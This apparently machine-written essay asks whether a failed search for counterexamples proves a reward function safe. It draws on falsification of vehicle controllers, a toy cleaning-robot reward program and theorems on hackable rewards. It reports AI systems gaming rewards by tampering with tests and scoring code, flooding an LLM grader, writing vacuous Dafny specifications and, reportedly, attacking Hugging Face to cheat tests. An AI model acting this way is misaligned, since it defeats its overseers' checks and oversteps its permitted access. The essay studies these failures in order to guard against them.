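# What a failed falsification search does and does not license about a reward function's safety

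## Reward programs, safety properties and the search for counterexamples

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, to make actions that earned more reward more likely. The designers choose the reward function, which computes the reward. Anything they wanted but failed to put into that function has no effect on training.

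Some reward functions are learned models fitted to human judgements, but many are ordinary code. A robot's reward code may compute a score from a few sensor readings. For language models, the common form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) defines as training in which a program checks each answer and returns the reward. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) gives the typical cases as checkers for mathematical answers, validators for the structured commands that a model sends to other software, and test suites for code. All of these are reward programs, and like other programs they have bugs.

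A bug in a reward program matters more than most bugs because training amplifies it. If an agent stumbles on a behaviour that earns full reward without doing the intended task, the training algorithm makes that behaviour more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the behaviour is an exploit. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, retells some early examples: a boat in a video game that circled to collect bonus items and never finished the race, and a simulated claw that hovered in front of a ball so that a human judge thought the claw had grabbed it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described systems that reached impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in its scoring code. Test suites are easy to exploit partly because they check so little. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from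 the Qwen team of AI developers, test-based rewards for coding agents evaluate only the final state of the code, not how the agent got there.

People who build reward programs have therefore started to attack them before training begins. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which presents a benchmark for coding agents, tests its own graders with submissions designed to earn reward without doing the work. A successful attack reveals a flaw that should be fixed, but it is much less clear what the builders may conclude when an attack fails.

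### How falsification works for cars and aircraft

Engineers who test vehicle controllers have met the same difficulty and have more developed methods. They call the search falsification. In *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan contrast falsification, which looks for one input that violates a specification, with verification, which looks for a proof that every permitted input satisfies the specification. They call the result inconclusive if either search finds nothing.

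*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) demonstrates the whole procedure on a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The inputs are the throttle and brake positions over 50 seconds, and the outputs include the car's speed.

The engineer first writes the property in a form a computer can check. "The car should not go too fast" is too vague, so falsification tools use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its operators, such as "always" and "eventually", each have a time window. The property here is that speed is always at most 120 from 0 to 20 seconds. This is a safety property as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses the term, meaning that it rules out a particular bad event, so one concrete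 run is enough to refute it.

A driver could move the pedals at any instant, so there are infinitely many possible inputs to search. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues represent each input with ten numbers: seven throttle values and three brake values. The values are evenly spaced in time, with interpolation between them. The search therefore cannot find a violation that requires finer pedal movements than this.

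The simulator runs each candidate, and a monitor computes the robustness of the run. Robustness is a number that is positive when the property holds and negative when the run violates it, and its size measures the margin. For the speed limit it is

robustness = the smallest value of 120 − speed(t), for t from 0 to 20 seconds.

A few rules extend this idea to complicated properties, so that each run gets a single number however long the formula is. The robustness of a simple comparison is its margin. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest value over the time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

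That number turns the search for a violation into an optimisation problem. An optimiser proposes an input, receives its robustness, and uses the results so far to look for an input with lower robustness. The nested minimums and maximums make the function jagged, usually with many local minimums, so most tools use derivative-free methods such as simulated annealing, genetic algorithms or Bayesian optimisation. In the car example, full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards gives a peak speed of 119.6 inside the window and a robustness of +0.42. (The car does exceed 120 shortly after the twentieth second, which the property allows.) Full throttle all the way through reaches 120.2, for a robustness of −0.21, so this input is a counterexample. The first attempt is still useful to the search, because a robustness as low as 0.42 is a sign that similar inputs may violate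 the property.

The loop stops when it finds a counterexample or the budget runs out. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) covers the 2025 edition of a yearly competition for such tools, in which two of the tools had a cap of 1,500 simulations or search steps. The benchmarks include an F-16 controller that must keep the aircraft's altitude above zero for 15 seconds from a range of starting angles. The tool presented in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) declares failure if time runs out before it has a valid counterexample. That seems the right word, because the search has not settled whether a counterexample exists.

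The optimiser need not be a numerical method, and the quality of its search depends a great deal on the information it has. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model as the optimiser, and it needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools on 14 of 21 specifications. On six of them it typically found a violation at the first attempt, before it had any robustness values to work from. It could do so because the prompt included the names of the inputs and outputs, and names such as "throttle" and "speed" helped it choose where to begin.

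### What changes when the object is a reward program

The loop carries over fairly easily to reward programs, but the inputs come from a different source. For a car, they are pedal movements, gusts of wind or other traffic. Corso and colleagues assign a probability to each such disturbance, which makes sense because gusts of wind occur whether or not they would cause a crash. The input to a reward program is whatever the policy does, and training pushes the policy towards inputs that score well, so an auditor has no natural source for each input's probability.

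It is also harder to recognise a counterexample in a reward program than in the simulator, which reports the car's speed directly. In Ray's account, the dangerous event is that the reward program accepts a wrong answer. To detect this, the auditor needs a way to judge correctness that is independent of the program under test. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows how much the result depends on this judgement. Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs with a test suite for each, and asked a language model for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. The model appeared to succeed on 14 tasks. Rajan then compared each passing patch with the reference fix, partly by running both on the same inputs, and found that on three of those tasks the "exploits" were correct fixes. That left 11 tasks, or 22.4%.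 Even this figure may overstate the attacker's success, since a patch can differ from the reference on inputs that don't matter. The difference showed up on an input described in the bug report on only four tasks.

Other changes make the auditor's work easier. A single run of a heavy physical simulation can take hours, while a small reward program finishes in well under a second, so a search can make many more attempts. The auditor usually has the source code as well. In Corso and colleagues' terms, the program is then a white box, whose workings the auditor can inspect, while a large vehicle simulation is often a black box, where the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. Access to the source code makes proof a serious option for reward programs.

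Ray's own search is a form of fuzzing, feeding a program large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote graders with typical careless mistakes, such as accepting the first number anywhere in a response, and generated wrong answers to match. The faulty graders accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong software commands and 56% of the wrong programs. Because Ray planted those bugs, the rates show how many wrong answers one bad line can let through but are little evidence of how common such lines are. The tests on existing tools are more informative about that. A mathematics checker called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of one type, though whether these count as errors depends on how strict a format the task requires. A validator called jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong commands, but it also failed to parse any of them, so this result is no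 evidence that it can tell a good command from a bad one.

The approach predates the current interest in verifiable rewards. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) applied it to learned reward models. Before any agent was deployed, the method synthesised behaviour that would maximise the reward, to expose bad states that the model scored as good.

### A cleaning robot

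The rest of this discussion uses the example of a cleaning robot whose reward program takes two inputs. The first, c, is the share of the floor the robot has cleaned, from 0 to 1. The second, s, is a sensor reading, a whole number from 0 to 65,535, where 57,005 is an error code.

```
def reward(c, s):
    if s == 57005:
        return 10
    if c >= 0.99:
        return 10
    return 12 * c * (1 - c)
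```

A programmer may have added the first branch so that the robot would not lose reward because of a broken sensor. But it also lets a robot that can trigger the error code, perhaps by knocking the sensor against a wall, collect full reward on a dirty floor.

The audit property is that the reward stays under 10 whenever c is under 0.99. Put less formally, no unfinished job earns the reward of a finished one. For any input with c under 0.99 the robustness is 10 minus the reward:

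| c | s | Reward | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1,000 | 1.92 | 8.08 |
| 0.50 | 30,000 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| 0.20 | 57,004 | 1.92 | 8.08 |
| 0.20 | 57,005 | 10.00 | 0.00 |

On the ordinary branch the reward peaks at 3, when half the floor is clean, so robustness there never falls below 7. These values don't show where the error code is, and a reading of 57,004 looks no more suspicious than a reading of 1,000. The property fails abruptly, unlike in the car example, where speed rose gradually to the limit as the throttle opened.

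The counterexample in the last row has a robustness of exactly 0, so a search that stops only at a negative robustness would miss it. It is still a violation, because the property requires a reward strictly under 10 and the reward here is exactly 10. A search on this program should therefore stop when the robustness is zero or below. *PART-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) counts a robustness of zero or less as a violation. Corso and colleagues let the tester set a small threshold and count any robustness below it as a violation. For the robot, any threshold above 0 and up to 7 gives the right answer.

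The flaw in these six lines is easy to spot, so the reader can check by hand what each method would report. Flaws in real graders are harder to find because those graders parse text, extract answers, run other people's code and enforce time limits, often through libraries that the auditor did not write.

### From "the search found nothing" to "the reward function is safe"

Suppose a team runs a clean search on its reward program, meaning a falsification search that uses up its budget without finding a counterexample, and then reports that the reward function is safe. This kind of reasoning is respectable in engineering. Corso and colleagues describe a system as "deemed safe if no failure has been found after adequate exploration", or if the estimated probability of failure is low enough. The first criterion depends heavily on what counts as adequate. Pedrielli and colleagues call falsification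 tools best-effort methods that cannot guarantee the absence of violations once the budget is spent, and they see this as a major reason why certification procedures cannot use them.

The team's conclusion needs four premises:

1. The audit property captures what matters about the reward.
2. The search space contains everything a policy could do.
3. The search would have found a violation if there were one.
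4. Training will not leave the conditions that the search tested.

Even when the search is sound, the property may be too weak to rule out a bad reward function. If the error-code branch is deleted from the robot's program, the audit property holds for every input. But the program still returns 3 when half the floor is clean and 1.08 when nine-tenths of it is, so a robot that cannot quite reach 99% earns more reward by stopping halfway. No search would report this, however long it ran, because it does not violate the property. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives a general definition of when a reward is hackable, which is one way to require more than a single hand-written property.

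An auditor who believed that the sensor only returned values up to 4,095 could test every one of them and never meet 57,005, because it lay outside the search space. The gap is wider with coding agents, because they can do more than submit an answer. The US standards agency NIST relays reports of models that modified the tests or the scoring code, or got hold of the answer used to check their work. A search over submitted answers would not cover such moves, so the graders in *Multi-step SWE* run the agent's code under a restricted account that can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs. A list of grader inputs is also unlikely to have included what OpenAI models did in July 2026, when, as Rogero recounts, they carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been set.

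The premise about the search itself has the most direct evidence, and that evidence is not encouraging. Rajan repeated the audit of the 49 tasks with a stronger language model and the same prompt. The share of hackable tasks rose from 22.4% to an average of 57.8% over three runs, and 35 tasks were hackable in at least one run. The weaker model had found no exploit in 38 tasks, so at least 24 of those had one all along, counting as an exploit any passing patch that behaves differently from the reference. Rajan concludes that a hackability rate describes the tests and the attacker together, and the same must be true of a search that finds no exploits.

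The remaining premise concerns what happens after the search. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) observed that designers check a reward against the scenarios they happen to think of, and that agents then inevitably encounter new ones. Training can also create new scenarios. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent trained with the benchmark's grader as its reward function. The agent learned to fill its messages with strings that looked like increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model that did part of the grading and led it to pass wrong answers. Adding a check on style to the grader stopped the exploit in later experiments. There is some evidence that this was not an isolated case. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning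 substantially increases how often models exploit the literal specification of a task.

A proof that no counterexample exists would remove the need to trust the search, but it would not show that the property was the right one, that the model of the inputs was complete, or that the inputs reached in training would stay within that model.

### Two uses of "sound"

The word "sound" describes opposite guarantees in the literature on search and on proof. Smaragdakis (2016) points out that a sound dynamic analysis, which runs the program, typically means one that warns only of true bugs, whereas a sound static analysis, which examines the code without running it, means one that catches all bugs. A falsifier is sound in the sense that its counterexamples are real, since it ran the program on those inputs and the property failed, while a proof method is sound in the sense that its proofs are valid.

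Both usages have defenders. Godefroid (2005) argued in *The soundness of bugs is what matters* that most verification research aims to find defects, so it should focus on real bugs and avoid false alarms. *In Defense of Soundiness* starts from the other convention, under which a sound analysis must account for every possible execution of the program. *Outcome Logic* (2023) shows the same split in formal reasoning between Hoare logic, the classic method for proving programs correct, which has no false negatives, and the newer incorrectness logic, which has no false positives.

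Neither guarantee is very useful on its own. A falsifier is sound in Godefroid's sense whether it tries one input or a billion, and a proof method that always returns "cannot prove it" is sound in the other sense. An auditor who hears that a falsifier is sound may mistake its failure to find a counterexample for a proof. To avoid this, "sound analysis" will from here on mean only an analysis that returns "proved" when, and only when, it has established the property for every input in its model.

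## What it would mean for a reward function to be safe

A team that calls its reward function safe could mean any of three things:

1. The code satisfies a stated property on every input.
2. No behaviour that is possible in the environment earns high reward while failing the task.
3. No policy optimised for this reward does worse by the true goal.

We can call these the code claim, the behaviour claim and the policy claim. The code claim is about the program's text, and an auditor can sometimes prove it from that text alone. The behaviour claim also depends on the sensors, files and machinery that supply the program's inputs. The policy claim depends on all of that, as well as on what training might produce and what the designers wanted.

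### A proved property and a dirty floor

Suppose the programmer deletes the error-code branch from the cleaning robot's reward program:

```
def reward(c, s):
    if c >= 0.99:
        return 10
    return 12 * c * (1 - c)
```

The code claim is now true of the audit property. Every input with c under 0.99 reaches the last line, and c(1 − c) is never more than 1/4, so the result is never more than 3. Because this proof covers every such input, a search could not strengthen it.

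But the program can't check the floor itself and relies on another component to supply c. Suppose that component is a camera on the robot, with software that estimates how much of the floor is clean. The robot could make the camera report a clean floor by parking in front of the one tile it has already mopped. The program would then receive c = 1 and return a reward of 10, even though the room is dirty. This doesn't violate the property, because c is above 0.99. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* treats this kind of tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

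Now give the robot an accurate camera that it cannot fool. The behaviour claim then holds, at least if "high reward" means 10, but the policy claim still fails. Compare two policies on a cluttered floor. The first cleans half the floor and stops, for a reward of 3 every time. The second tries to clean everything, finishes one time in five, and otherwise gets stuck with nine-tenths done. Its average reward is

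0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1.08 = 2.86.

So training would favour the robot that stops halfway, although the one that tries to finish leaves 92% of the floor clean on average. Trying to finish has a higher expected reward than stopping halfway only if the robot succeeds more than about 21.5% of the time.

### When two reward functions are hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives a precise version of the policy claim, which several later papers adopt. It compares two reward functions, which one can think of as the proxy that the agent trains on and the true reward that expresses what the designers want. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under the first function, with later rewards possibly discounted, and J₂(π) for the same quantity under the second. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two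 policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The functions are *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Switching between the two policies on the cluttered floor can do both, if the true reward is the average share of floor cleaned. The definition makes no assumption about which policies training will visit or in what order. The paper defends this on the grounds that optimisation in deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood and its results are erratic.

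The paper gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, and the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. There are eight policies, one for each combination of rooms, and the two functions are unhackable on those eight because leaving out the kitchen creates some ties but reverses no ranking. If the proxy rewards only the attic, however, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, and the true reward ranks them the other way round.

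The harmless case was unhackable over eight policies, but it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random, even though neither reward function changes. For example, one policy might clean the attic one day in a hundred and otherwise do nothing, while another cleans the kitchen every day. The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom gives the first policy an average of 0.01 and the second 0, but their true values are 0.01 and 1.

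The paper's first theorem shows that this is what normally happens. It sets aside two uninteresting cases. A reward function is *trivial* on a set of policies if it gives them all the same value, and two functions are *equivalent* if they put the policies in the same order. The theorem is that if the policy set contains an open set, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on it must be equivalent. "Contains an open set" means, roughly, that there is some policy in the set whose action probabilities one can nudge in any direction, by a small amount, without leaving the set. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition. (The paper's abstract mentions only the exception for a constant reward, but the theorem also allows equivalent ones.)

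The reason is geometric. A policy's visit counts are how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its expected reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts, and policies further along that direction score higher. If two reward functions point in even slightly different directions, some small step raises the score on one and lowers it on the other. A policy set with room for a step in every direction contains the policies at both ends of that step, which the two functions rank in opposite order.

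Excluding bad policies, which a competent training algorithm would not settle on, does not avoid this result. It still holds on the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best, and on the set of almost deterministic policies, because both contain open sets.

The second theorem gives a different answer for finite policy sets. For any reward function and any finite set of policies that meets a mild condition, there is a non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with respect to the first but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually rotates the first function until it reverses the ranking of some pair of policies. Just before the reversal, the two policies tie, which does not count as a reversal. The original condition was that at least two of the policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the visit counts must also not all lie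 on one line. If they do, a reward function can only keep the first function's order, reverse it or make all the policies equal, and none of these gives the kind of function the theorem describes.

Both theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends on the current state and action, not the whole history. Within those limits, they hold no matter how the environment behaves. The finite result guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists, not that the designer's proxy is one. The attic-only reward, for example, is hackable even on a set of eight policies. It is also unclear whether the finite result applies to the systems people now train. Language models usually sample their outputs, so their policies are stochastic, but a network cannot adjust every probability independently, so the policies it can represent may not contain an open set.

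### Safe for which policies, and by which goal?

"This reward function is safe" is therefore an incomplete statement, much as "this bridge is strong enough" is incomplete without a load. To be complete, the policy claim has to specify a set of policies, a true goal and an environment.

The policy set can be very small. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a reward unhackable relative to two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the reward under repair. This guarantee is useful to someone who will deploy one of the two, but it doesn't cover the intermediate policies that training produces, including the one it ends with if it stops early.

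Whether a reward function is safe depends just as much on the goal. Without the error-code branch, the robot's program gives about 0.24 to a steady robot that always cleans 98% of the floor, and an average of 5 to a gambler that finishes the whole floor half the time and does nothing the other half. If the owner wants as much clean floor as possible, this ranking is badly wrong, because the steady robot cleans 98% of the floor on average and the gambler cleans 50%. If the room is an operating theatre that is useless unless it is entirely clean, the ranking is right. The code is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which owner it was written for.

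An auditor also cannot recover the goal by watching the reward program run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) considers a checker that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Its hypothetical monitor sees the complete training record, including every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient. Correctness affects training only through the verdicts, so the record has the same probability distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. No monitor can therefore tell the two cases apart from the record alone. Even a monitor that knows some accepted answers are wrong has no guarantee of identifying them. The paper solves this by adding separate correctness labels for some accepted answers. An auditor of a reward program needs similar outside information, and the audit property is one way to supply a little of it.

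*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability "clearly too restrictive", since in general only a rescaled copy of the true reward satisfies it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* partly agrees. Its definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward, even when training is very unlikely to produce them. The paper's example is a dishwashing agent that solves climate change while it is being trained. The paper also stresses that a hackable pair of reward functions need not lead to any actual hacking. It suggests ignoring reversals where the true values differ by less than some tolerance. On the cluttered floor, the reversal would still count at any tolerance below 0.42 of a floor.

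A policy can do worse than another without doing harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes comparing an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. Performance below that baseline is detrimental, though not necessarily catastrophic. The paper's example is a robot that knocks over a vase. By this standard, the robot that stops halfway is beneficial, because the floor ends up cleaner than it would have been without the robot, but the result is still poor for the owner. A team that makes the policy claim should therefore specify which comparison it means, because a reward function could easily pass the test against no robot and fail the test against a better-behaved one.

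### Exact checkers that rewarded the wrong thing

Experiments with program verifiers suggest that these gaps would remain even if the reward came from a mathematical proof rather than a sloppy grader. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that is about as exact as a grader can be. The programmer writes down what a piece of code must guarantee, in clauses that begin with "ensures", and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets those guarantees on every input. It is built never to confirm a false guarantee, though it sometimes fails to confirm a true one.

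In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write Dafny code, with full reward for code that verified and partial credit for code that only compiled. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then read the model's answers to the five held-out tasks logged during the training run. One was a packing problem whose specification required only that the result be at least zero. The model's solution returned 0, and the verifier correctly approved it.

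Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm. Its specification contained a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. This seems a milder failure because the resulting program is correct, but the task no longer tested whether the model could write it. Tan calls both cases specification hacking.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the 0.581 was hollow. Tan then had a language model rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in a larger benchmark for difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the task, and how much it gave away. A new training run on the 1,149 tasks that passed this filter reached at most 0.247 on held-out ones. The lower score fits the diagnosis, but the filter also removed easy tasks, so some of the drop must come from harder problems.

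In Tan's experiment, the specifications came with the tasks. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, gave models finished code and trained them to write the specifications, which gave the models a more direct way to cheat. When the reward depended only on compiling and verifying, the share of specifications that passed the verifier rose, while the share at least as strong as a reference specification kept falling. The models had learned to drop clauses that were hard to prove and add ones that could not fail, such as a guarantee that "abc" equals "abc". For a program that searched a grid for a princess, the reference specification required the returned position to be on the grid and to contain the princess. The trained model's specification required only that each coordinate lie between −1 and the edge of the grid.

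Yan and colleagues repaired this with an additional reward for specifications that the verifier could prove at least as strong as the reference. This stopped the decline, though slightly fewer specifications verified. But the repair needs a reference specification, which here came from another language model, so the reward still depends on whether that model correctly specified what the code should do. Of 115 remaining failures that they analysed from a model trained by reinforcement learning, 60 were weak specifications, 51 were specifications that the verifier could not prove, and only 4 were trivial. Weak specifications are harder to catch by eye than trivial ones, such as a comparison of "abc" with itself.

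*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this weakness by running the code on an input, replacing the output with a wrong one, and checking whether the specification rejects it. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, a plausible specification is that the result is no smaller than any element. This specification accepts 100 as the result for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. In four such tests, a version that also assumed a non-empty list rejected one wrong output, and a better specification rejected three. The robot's audit property also does badly on this kind of test, since it would accept a reward of 9.99 for an untouched floor. The method has an important limit for reward programs, however, because it measures how closely a specification describes what the code does. If the code has a bug, a very close description will include the bug.

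A proof can also be about the wrong object. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to fix real software bugs by patching the repository, and also to write a small program that modelled the required behaviour and prove it correct. When a second model helped with the proofs, the best scores on held-out bugs were 88.1% for full verification of the small program and 72.5% for patches that passed the project's own tests. The verifier checked only the small program, so the proofs gave no guarantee about the patch. The robot's camera creates the same gap, so a proof about the number gives no guarantee about the floor.

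In all these cases, a falsification search would have done no better than the proof. A search for a counterexample to "the result is at least zero" finds nothing in a program that returns 0, because none exists. A bigger budget, a better optimiser or a sound analysis would give the auditor more confidence in the same unhelpful statement. Evidence from outside the checker exposed the problems. Tan read the answers, Yan and colleagues compared specifications with a reference, and Ma and colleagues ran the project's tests.

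### Properties that need only part of the goal

Checking narrow properties is still worthwhile, because showing that a reward function is bad takes much less knowledge of the goal than showing that it is good. The robot's owner may be unable to define a clean house, but knows that an error code isn't one. A counterexample to a well-chosen narrow property is a flaw on any reasonable account of what the owner wants, and the team can fix it before the robot learns to exploit it.

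On this basis, an auditor can write several kinds of property. Some specify what should not affect the reward. The robot's reward should not depend on the sensor reading s, so two inputs with the same c should always earn the same reward. The original program breaks this rule at the error code. Other properties specify the direction in which the reward may change, such as the rule that a cleaner floor never earns less. To write this rule, the auditor needs to know that a clean floor is good, but not how good. The rule also catches the flaw that the audit property missed, which is that cleaning half the floor earns more than cleaning nine-tenths of it. Replacing the last line with `return 3 * c` removes this flaw.

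Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested a property of the first kind. Each of their tasks describes some trains and which way each one goes, and the model has to find the rule, for instance that trains with a red car go east. The checker tests only whether an answer gives the right direction for the trains in the task, so a bare list of the eastbound trains passes. Helff and colleagues also checked each answer on a copy of the task with the trains and cars renamed, where a real rule still works but a list fails. GPT-5-mini produced no such shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. In a separate experiment, they trained two identical models, one with each checker. Training with the original checker produced a growing gap between the scores from the two checks, while training with the renaming check kept the gap near zero. These results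 come from a single family of logic puzzles, but it is encouraging that the fix required only the observation that names shouldn't matter, not a definition of good reasoning.

Another group of properties protects the grading process. Ma and colleagues reject any submission that alters the specification or tells the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove. They set the penalties so that a submission that passes verification in either way scores below an honest partial attempt. An auditor can write similar rules for most graders, such as that an empty answer earns nothing and that a crash or timeout never counts as a pass. Where even a partial rule is hard to state, Ray recommends running a strict and a permissive version of the grader, so that a person has to inspect only the cases where they differ.

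For the robot, the results are as follows.

| Property | Original program | Error-code branch removed | Last line also replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is under 10 whenever c is under 0.99 | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| The sensor reading s never changes the reward | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| A higher c never earns less | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| A dirty floor never earns 10 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

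The final version still gives the gambler a higher reward than the steady robot, 5 against 2.94, and whether that is a flaw depends on the owner. The bottom row shows a flaw for any owner, but no analysis of the code can remove it, because it concerns the floor and not c. To check it, the auditor would need a model of how the camera turns a room into a number and of what the robot can do to the camera, and a proof would hold only to the extent that the model was accurate. Putting the camera on the ceiling, out of the robot's reach, would probably help more than any further work on the program.

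## Why finding no counterexample is not a proof

Suppose the audit property is a good one and the team wants to establish only the code claim, that the program satisfies the property on every input. The claim requires robustness to be positive on every input, but a clean search shows only that it was positive on the inputs it tried. To conclude that the claim holds, the auditor needs a reason to think the untried inputs are no worse, and the search rarely supplies one. Waga (2020) complains in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* that engineers learn very little from a failed falsification.

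A better optimiser would not solve this in general. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) notes that it is undecidable whether a computer-controlled physical system meets its specification, meaning no algorithm can always finish with the right answer. So no method can find the exact minimum robustness for every system. This result does not settle what a search can show about a particular system, which depends on how the search might have missed a counterexample.

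### Rare counterexamples in a large space

In the yearly competition for falsification tools, many searches find no counterexample even though the system has a flaw. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, in which each tool had ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. One requirement, AT1, is the speed limit from the automatic-transmission example, which full throttle breaks. Another, AT6b, requires the car to stay below a speed of 50 for the first eight seconds if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds. The table gives the number of trials that found a counterexample on "instance 1", where each team chose how to represent the input signals.

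| Search | How it works | AT1 | AT6b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Draws inputs uniformly | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| ARIsTEO | Searches a fast approximation of the system | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing with hand-written hints | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ConBO-LS | Bayesian optimisation | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| ForeSee | Tree search over the parts of the formula | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
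| FalCAuN | Learns a finite-state model and checks it | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Two of these rows need a caveat. ConBO-LS had one budget of 1,500 simulations for all ten transmission requirements. CRLFal used at most 100 simulations per trial and ran only on "instance 2", which fixes the input format, and its team copied the results across.

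Random search tried 15,000 inputs for AT1 without finding a counterexample, probably because counterexamples occupy a tiny part of the input space. Even full throttle throughout exceeds the limit by only 0.21. Suppose, for illustration, that a violation needs four throttle values in the top tenth of their range and one brake value in the bottom tenth. A random input then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a counterexample, and a search of 15,000 random inputs would find none about 86% of the time.

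*Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022) notes that many falsification problems have counterexamples at corners like this one, where inputs take their extreme values. That probably explains FalCAuN's success on AT1. FalCAuN considers only three throttle values (0, 50 and 100) and two brake values (0 and 325), so the right corner is one of relatively few inputs it can try. ATheNA's operators also directed it towards this corner, with a hint for AT1 that favoured high throttle and low brakes, but it still found no counterexample in any of its ten trials.

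Two of ForeSee's ten trials found no counterexample to a requirement that the other eight refuted. A single search that finds no counterexample therefore doesn't show that the requirement holds.

### Local minima

An optimiser that lowers robustness in small steps can stop at a point where every small change raises it, even though much lower values exist elsewhere. In the cleaning robot's program, a search that starts on the ordinary branch will move towards c = 0.5, where robustness is 7, and stay there.

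Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018) give a more realistic example in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*. They tested a steam condenser with a neural-network controller that had to keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th to the 35th second. The highest possible robustness is therefore 0.25, in the middle of that band. They started a gradient-based search from three different constant steam flows, and each time robustness fell from around 0.2 to about 0.0003 or slightly less, without becoming negative. Because three independent starts ended at almost the same positive number, an auditor might easily have taken it for the true minimum.

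Random sampling found no counterexamples in 50 runs, and neither did simulated annealing, with about 600 simulations per run, even though counterexamples existed. When Yaghoubi and Fainekos combined either method with the gradient-based search, the combination found a counterexample in all 50 runs, after an average of 87 simulations with random sampling and 62 with annealing. The sampler supplied new starting points, and the gradient method covered the last small distance to a counterexample.

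The same condenser is still a benchmark in the competition. No tool that reported results on it in 2026 found a counterexample. But in the 2025 report by Khandait and colleagues, a tool called FReaK found a counterexample in all ten trials, using 45 simulations on average. FReaK did not enter in 2026.

### Flat robustness

An optimiser uses differences in robustness to choose where to search next, so it has no guidance where robustness is constant. In the robot's program, for any fixed c below 0.99, robustness is the same at every sensor reading except 57,005.

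*Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives an exact limit on how quickly a black-box method can search a function of this shape, which researchers call a needle. If the needle could be at any of N points, no method can do better than trying points at random without repeats, which takes (N + 1)/2 tries on average. Every miss returns the same value, so the method learns only that the needle is not at that point, and it would do just as well with a list of guesses fixed in advance. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out that this limit applies to hill climbers, evolutionary algorithms and every other black-box optimiser.

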